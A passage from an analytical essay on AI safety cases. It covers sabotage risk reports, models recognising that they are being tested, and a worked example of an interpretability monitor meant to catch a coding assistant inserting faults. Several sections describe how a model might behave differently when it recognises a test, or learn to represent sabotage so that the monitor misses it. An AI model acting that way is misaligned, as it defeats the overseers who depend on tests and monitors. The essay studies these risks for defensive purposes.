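In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. They did not think this was enough by itself, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one at a time. An internal team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the work. Both agreed with the assessed level of risk but questioned some of the evidence and arguments.

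Anthropic avoided the name "safety case" because it did not claim to have met a level of safety set in advance. Bowman adds that in other industries the name implies methods backed by decades of failure statistics. His team had hoped to show separately that the model would never attempt sabotage. He thinks this almost works for current models, but the team could not exclude rare failures in which something in a conversation makes the model act out of character. The team ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims. While working through them, it also found where an interpretability method that Anthropic had not prioritized could make the argument much stronger.

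Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 comes closer to a claim of absence. It argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. It supports this with four claims, which concern the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and its alignment assessment. Each claim supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The report uses interpretability mainly in the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests, and none of the four claims is that researchers have examined the mechanism and found it safe.

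Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose two checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in a hundred, but if both fail because the model recognises tests, they will still miss it one time in ten. Anthropic lists undetected test awareness as a limitation of its argument. Imperfect evidence from inside the network is still valuable here, because a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may have different activations from a safe model.

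Anthropic has since revised its overall judgement because of behavioural evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing recent incidents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the next version, tentatively agrees with "low". But he describes such ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes an intuitive judgement.

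The most developed use of interpretability in these documents is to measure test awareness. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A count of written suspicions would probably miss some of these cases, as with earlier Claude models.

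cheema objects that the figure does not reveal what readers most need to know. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or worse, as OpenAI's comparison with real use suggests, and Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, nobody can tell how far to adjust the results of the audit.

Anthropic has used interventions to estimate this effect before, including with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed representations of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in recent earlier models. Such experiments directly address the realist's second premise by showing how far behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour elsewhere. They require a true label for whatever the researchers suppress, but not a complete account of the network.

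## How much falsehood a safety case can tolerate

Experiments can make a label more credible but never prove it, so whoever approves a safety case has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision is partly moral. We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

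### The cost of being wrong

Decision theory has a simple way to calculate how much evidence is enough. Suppose that acting on a hypothesis gains *G* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false, while doing nothing changes nothing. If the hypothesis has probability *p*, acting pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The coding company might hypothesise that high readings will pick out faulty code in customers' projects as well as they did in testing. If this is true, the notes in the editor save programmers three million euros' worth of time, and if it is false, they waste one million. The company should therefore offer the notes if the hypothesis is more than 25 per cent likely to be true. Replacing human review with the monitor might also save three million, but if the hypothesis is false, undetected sabotage could cost 297 million, so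 the probability would have to exceed 99 per cent. If the researchers put it at 90 per cent, the company should offer the notes and keep the human reviewers.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued against Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He used cases like that of a scientist who has to say whether a batch of vaccine is free of live polio virus, when a doctor may want to give it to children and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so if the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet.

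Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent, so the same question arises about that hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept it either, though he admitted this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) makes the more practical reply that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. For example, toxicologists who study whether dioxin causes cancer have to choose a threshold for statistical significance. A strict threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and nobody who reads only the conclusion can undo that choice. The coding company's researchers similarly have to decide whether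 a program that passes its tests but fails on unusual inputs counts as faulty. If they count it as sound, their direction may miss the kind of fault a saboteur would choose, and a manager who hears "90 per cent" will not know that such faults were left out.

Philosophers still disagree about this. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, warn that using social values to set standards of evidence encourages wishful thinking. Their warning applies to a company that would bear the losses from a delayed release itself while its customers would suffer most of the damage from sabotage. But a safety case leads to a decision, and nobody can make that decision sensibly without considering the consequences of a mistake.

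As a reasonable compromise, researchers could report a probability together with the choices behind it, and somebody else could set the threshold before seeing the results. Safety engineering already has a suitable person for this, the "risk owner", who Feakins and colleagues explain decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

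### How engineers use false models safely

Suppose an engineer uses the ideal gas law to choose a steel bottle for carbon dioxide. At half a litre per mole, the law gives a pressure of 50 bar, while the van der Waals equation gives 40. The error is on the cautious side, because it leads the engineer to choose a stronger bottle than necessary.

The same error would be dangerous if the bottle had to supply at least 45 bar to emergency equipment. The error can also change direction with the gas, and the ideal gas law underestimates the pressure of hydrogen in the same bottle. Hydrogen molecules attract each other only weakly, so the space they take up matters more, and the van der Waals equation gives about 52 bar. Engineers therefore specify the gases, pressures and temperatures for which they trust a formula. They also add a margin, and a bottle that can hold twice the calculated pressure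 will easily survive an extra 2 bar.

The margin is only reassuring because the engineer knows roughly how large the error can be. Barrett and colleagues describe this as the easiest situation for the user of an idealization, who knows how large the error is and when the model breaks down, and can check both against the real system. When a system is too complicated to test exhaustively, as language models are, users of a surrogate know the error only within the range they have tested.

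Few surrogates are guaranteed to err only on the safe side. Compact proofs provide this guarantee, but so far only for very small networks. The coding company can add a safety margin by having its monitor block programs at a lower reading. If sabotaged programs averaged 10 in testing and the monitor blocks anything above 4, it will still catch a sabotaged program that reads 5. The margin does not help if the network represents a fault along a different direction, because the reading could then be zero.

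Limits of validity are also hard to state. A pressure gauge shows when a gas has left the range in which a formula works, but no instrument shows when a program differs from the test programs in a way that matters. A direction that Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues fitted on one set of ordinary programming tasks failed on another. A company can at least limit its claim to one version of the model. Barrett and colleagues' safety case for RobotCorp, an invented robotics company, covers a particular model, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the AI agent may propose code but not merge it into the product until the company repeats its checks.

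RobotCorp's best safety margin is the hard physical limits its robots would have, which no software can override. These limits would protect people even if nobody understood the agent that wrote the code. The coding company sells software for many purposes and usually has no such limits, so it depends more on its monitor.

### Assurance 2.0

A company also needs a way to find the doubtful statements its argument relies on. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of safety case for this purpose. Wherever possible, each step should be deductive, meaning that its conclusion has to be true if the claims supporting it are true. The company then has to write down assumptions it might otherwise have left unstated. For example, the coding company can deduce "the monitor stops all deliberate sabotage" from "the monitor blocks every program with a high reading" only if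 it adds the claim that all deliberate sabotage produces a high reading. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of addition a side claim, and it needs evidence of its own.

Safety case writers also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and record what they did about each one. Some doubts will always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the conclusion justified if the writers have examined those doubts and no credible one would change it.

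They also require evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. If *c* is the claim and *e* is the evidence, one measure of the strength of the evidence is

(P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)) / (P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the company's direction tracks faults, the alternative is that it tracks clumsy programming, and the evidence is that the monitor caught a sabotaged program. For a clumsy program, the chance of a catch might be 95 per cent if the claim is true and 90 per cent if the alternative is true, which gives 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. For a neat program, the second chance might be only 10 per cent, which gives 0.85 / 1.05, or about 0.81. Catching a few neat sabotaged programs can therefore be better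 evidence than catching many clumsy ones. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements such as "low" and "high" over exact figures, and these would be enough to show the difference here.

Small doubts can add up over a long argument. If a conclusion depends on ten claims and a company is 99 per cent confident in each, the doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 10 per cent. A company that needs more confidence can make a weaker claim. For example, it might be unsure that its monitor catches 99 per cent of all sabotage but very confident that the monitor catches 90 per cent of the kinds the company has tested.

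### Keeping a record of falsehoods and ignorance

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody understands. He builds on Elgin's idea that a false model may be "true enough", and proposes adding two documents to the safety case. An Understanding Basis lists, among other things, the idealizations in the argument and explains why they are good enough for the decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker explains what they understand and why that is enough. Other people can challenge both documents. Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary.

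Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, turned the proposal into a procedure. They look for statements in a safety case that might be idealizations and sort them into felicitous falsehoods (in Elgin's sense), which are known to be inaccurate, and useful assumptions, which may or may not be true but which people adopt to proceed with the analysis. A statement with too little support to serve as either becomes a defeater.

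The decision-maker also has to distinguish between two kinds of understanding, direct grasp and warranted deference. They directly grasp a part of the case if they could reconstruct and defend it themselves. Warranted deference requires them to know what a part contributes to the argument and to give good reasons for trusting the people who produced it. They also list what they do not understand and record whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to learn more, justify deferring to someone else, or decline to decide.

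One entry in RobotCorp's list concerns the AI model's internal architecture. The participant understood only its role, but judged this harmless because only the model's results mattered. That is reasonable for RobotCorp, because its main controls check the code and restrict the robots. The coding company could not write the same entry, because its monitor depends on what happens inside the network. A company that uses a surrogate as evidence has to understand more about the network than one that relies on external controls.

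Barrett and colleagues tried the procedure on two cases. For RobotCorp, a team of four spent twelve weeks playing the roles of experts and decision-makers. They examined four possible idealizations in the Google DeepMind safety case they had hoped to reuse, including the assumption that an AI system hides its actions much as a human would. None qualified as a felicitous falsehood. Three became defeaters. The fourth was that oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees, which the team had found too vague to refute and had already replaced with a detection rate that RobotCorp could measure. They also changed the decision from whether to use the coding agent to whether to pay for further safety work.

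The second case, which Barrett and colleagues only sketched, was the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with current methods would cause a catastrophe. They accepted all four idealizations they considered, one with a reservation. These included treating AI systems trained by reinforcement learning as though they sought power. Accepting that one seems too generous, because whether such systems seek power is a disputed question of fact, whereas an engineer knows that the ideal gas law is false and can say by how much. Calling the statement a felicitous falsehood makes it sound better supported than it is. "Useful assumption" would have been more accurate by the definitions in the procedure.

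The trials suggest that the procedure helps people find weaknesses in an argument, though the method's developer took part and no other team wrote an ordinary safety case for comparison. The trials do not show whether the procedure can measure understanding. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for this, but nobody took them. For example, an expert hides an error in the safety case for the decision-maker to find, or changes one fact and asks what follows. Such tests matter because people judge their own understanding poorly, as Baer and colleagues found with users of flawed explanations. One member of the RobotCorp team worried that a well-built argument might have made them feel they understood before they did.

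### One idealization written out

The coding company could use the same procedure for its safety monitor. Its record of one idealization might look like this:

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Idealization | Whenever the assistant registers code as wrong, its activations move along the single direction *v*. |
| Known inaccuracy | The network probably represents different faults in different ways, and *v* may also respond to clumsy style. |
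| Decision | Whether to merge code without human review if its reading is 4 or less. |
| Justification | On neat, deliberate faults, a detector that uses all the activations leads to the same decisions. |
| What would defeat it | A deliberate fault with a reading of 4 or less, or a change to the assistant. |
| Understanding | The manager knows what the reading contributes to the argument and defers to the researchers on how to calculate it. |
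| Does the decision depend on it? | Yes |

The company checks the justification by comparing the single-direction detector with a less idealized one. Suppose the two disagree on 30 of 10,000 programs, and the single-direction detector would have approved all 30. If reviewers find nothing wrong with those programs, the idealization has passed the test. If they find sabotage in five, the idealization is not true enough for this decision, even though the detectors agreed on 99.7 per cent of the programs.

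However, both detectors learned from requested sabotage, so both could miss sabotage that nobody requested. The company is also relying on the claim that an assistant that knowingly inserts a fault always registers the code as wrong. Nobody knows whether this claim is false, so it is at best a useful assumption, not an idealization. Because the decision depends on it, the company should treat it as an unresolved defeater and keep the human reviewers.

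The company needs much less justification to use the same idealization for the notes in the editor. Checking a few hundred notes would show whether it is good enough, even if the assumption about what the assistant knows stays unresolved.

### Signing without believing

A manager may be able to sign a safety case without believing everything in it. Isaac Levi objected to Rudner's argument on the grounds that deciding how to act is different from deciding what to believe, and Henschen defends this objection. Bloomfield's definition of a commitment is also consistent with this distinction. He calls it "an accountable obligation" to treat something as true enough for reasoning and action. A person could accept that obligation without believing that the thing is literally true.

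This resembles what van Fraassen calls acceptance, but acceptance still requires belief in empirical adequacy. The manager would have to believe that the monitor will give the right result for every program the assistant ever writes. Most safety cases claim less, because they allow for some failures.

The manager does have to believe the main claim of the safety case, with as much confidence as the stakes require. A claim that sabotage will reach customers in fewer than one program in a million concerns observable events, so the manager can remain agnostic about what *v* represents. But if the claim is that the assistant will not *knowingly* insert faulty code, a manager who is agnostic about what the assistant knows will be unsure of the claim they are signing off on.

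Even with the first claim, the manager needs a reason to expect the monitor to work on new kinds of sabotage. If the only reason is that *v* tracks what the assistant knows, they cannot sign while withholding judgement about whether it does. That doubt would change the conclusion, so the case would not be justified by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard. Acceptance without belief is enough only when the manager has other grounds for confidence, such as representative tests or an independent safeguard.

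### After training against the surrogate

A neural network can change if developers use a surrogate to train it, whereas carbon dioxide behaves the same whether or not an engineer uses the ideal gas law. Suppose the coding company penalises the assistant during training whenever its reading on *v* is high. The assistant may stop inserting faults, or it may come to represent them in a way that *v* does not detect, and either change would lower the penalty.

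A low reading is therefore weaker evidence after such training. Before the training, the chance of a low reading might have been 95 per cent if the assistant was honest and 5 per cent if it was sabotaging the program, which gives a score of 0.90 on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure. Afterwards, the chances might be 99 and 97 per cent, which gives a score of about 0.01. Tests of the monitor from before the training cannot settle which figures apply. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers have checked a testing tool only against an earlier version of a system. If the requirements have since changed and the engineers know nothing more about the tool, they should give that evidence no weight.

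The company can run into the same problem if it uses the readings only to choose between models, not to train them. Suppose each round of retraining has a 10 per cent chance of removing the sabotage, a 5 per cent chance of hiding it from the monitor and an 85 per cent chance of leaving it visible. If the company keeps retraining until the monitor finds nothing, the chance of hidden sabotage rises from 5 per cent after one round to 5 / (5 + 10), or one in three.

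The label "this code is wrong" might still be true after all this. The direction could continue to represent faults when the assistant reviews other people's code, but no longer respond when the assistant inserts faults of its own. The surrogate would then describe the direction correctly but be useless for detecting sabotage. A realist could try to rule this out by showing beforehand that the assistant cannot sabotage a program without using *v*, but that result would apply only to the network tested. Further training could give the assistant a way to do it without *v*.

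After training, the company should therefore test the monitor again on new examples of sabotage, including neat ones. It should also keep a second surrogate only for checking, never for training or choosing a model. Even this one will gradually lose its value if the company retrains every time the check fails, so the safety case should record how many times that has happened.
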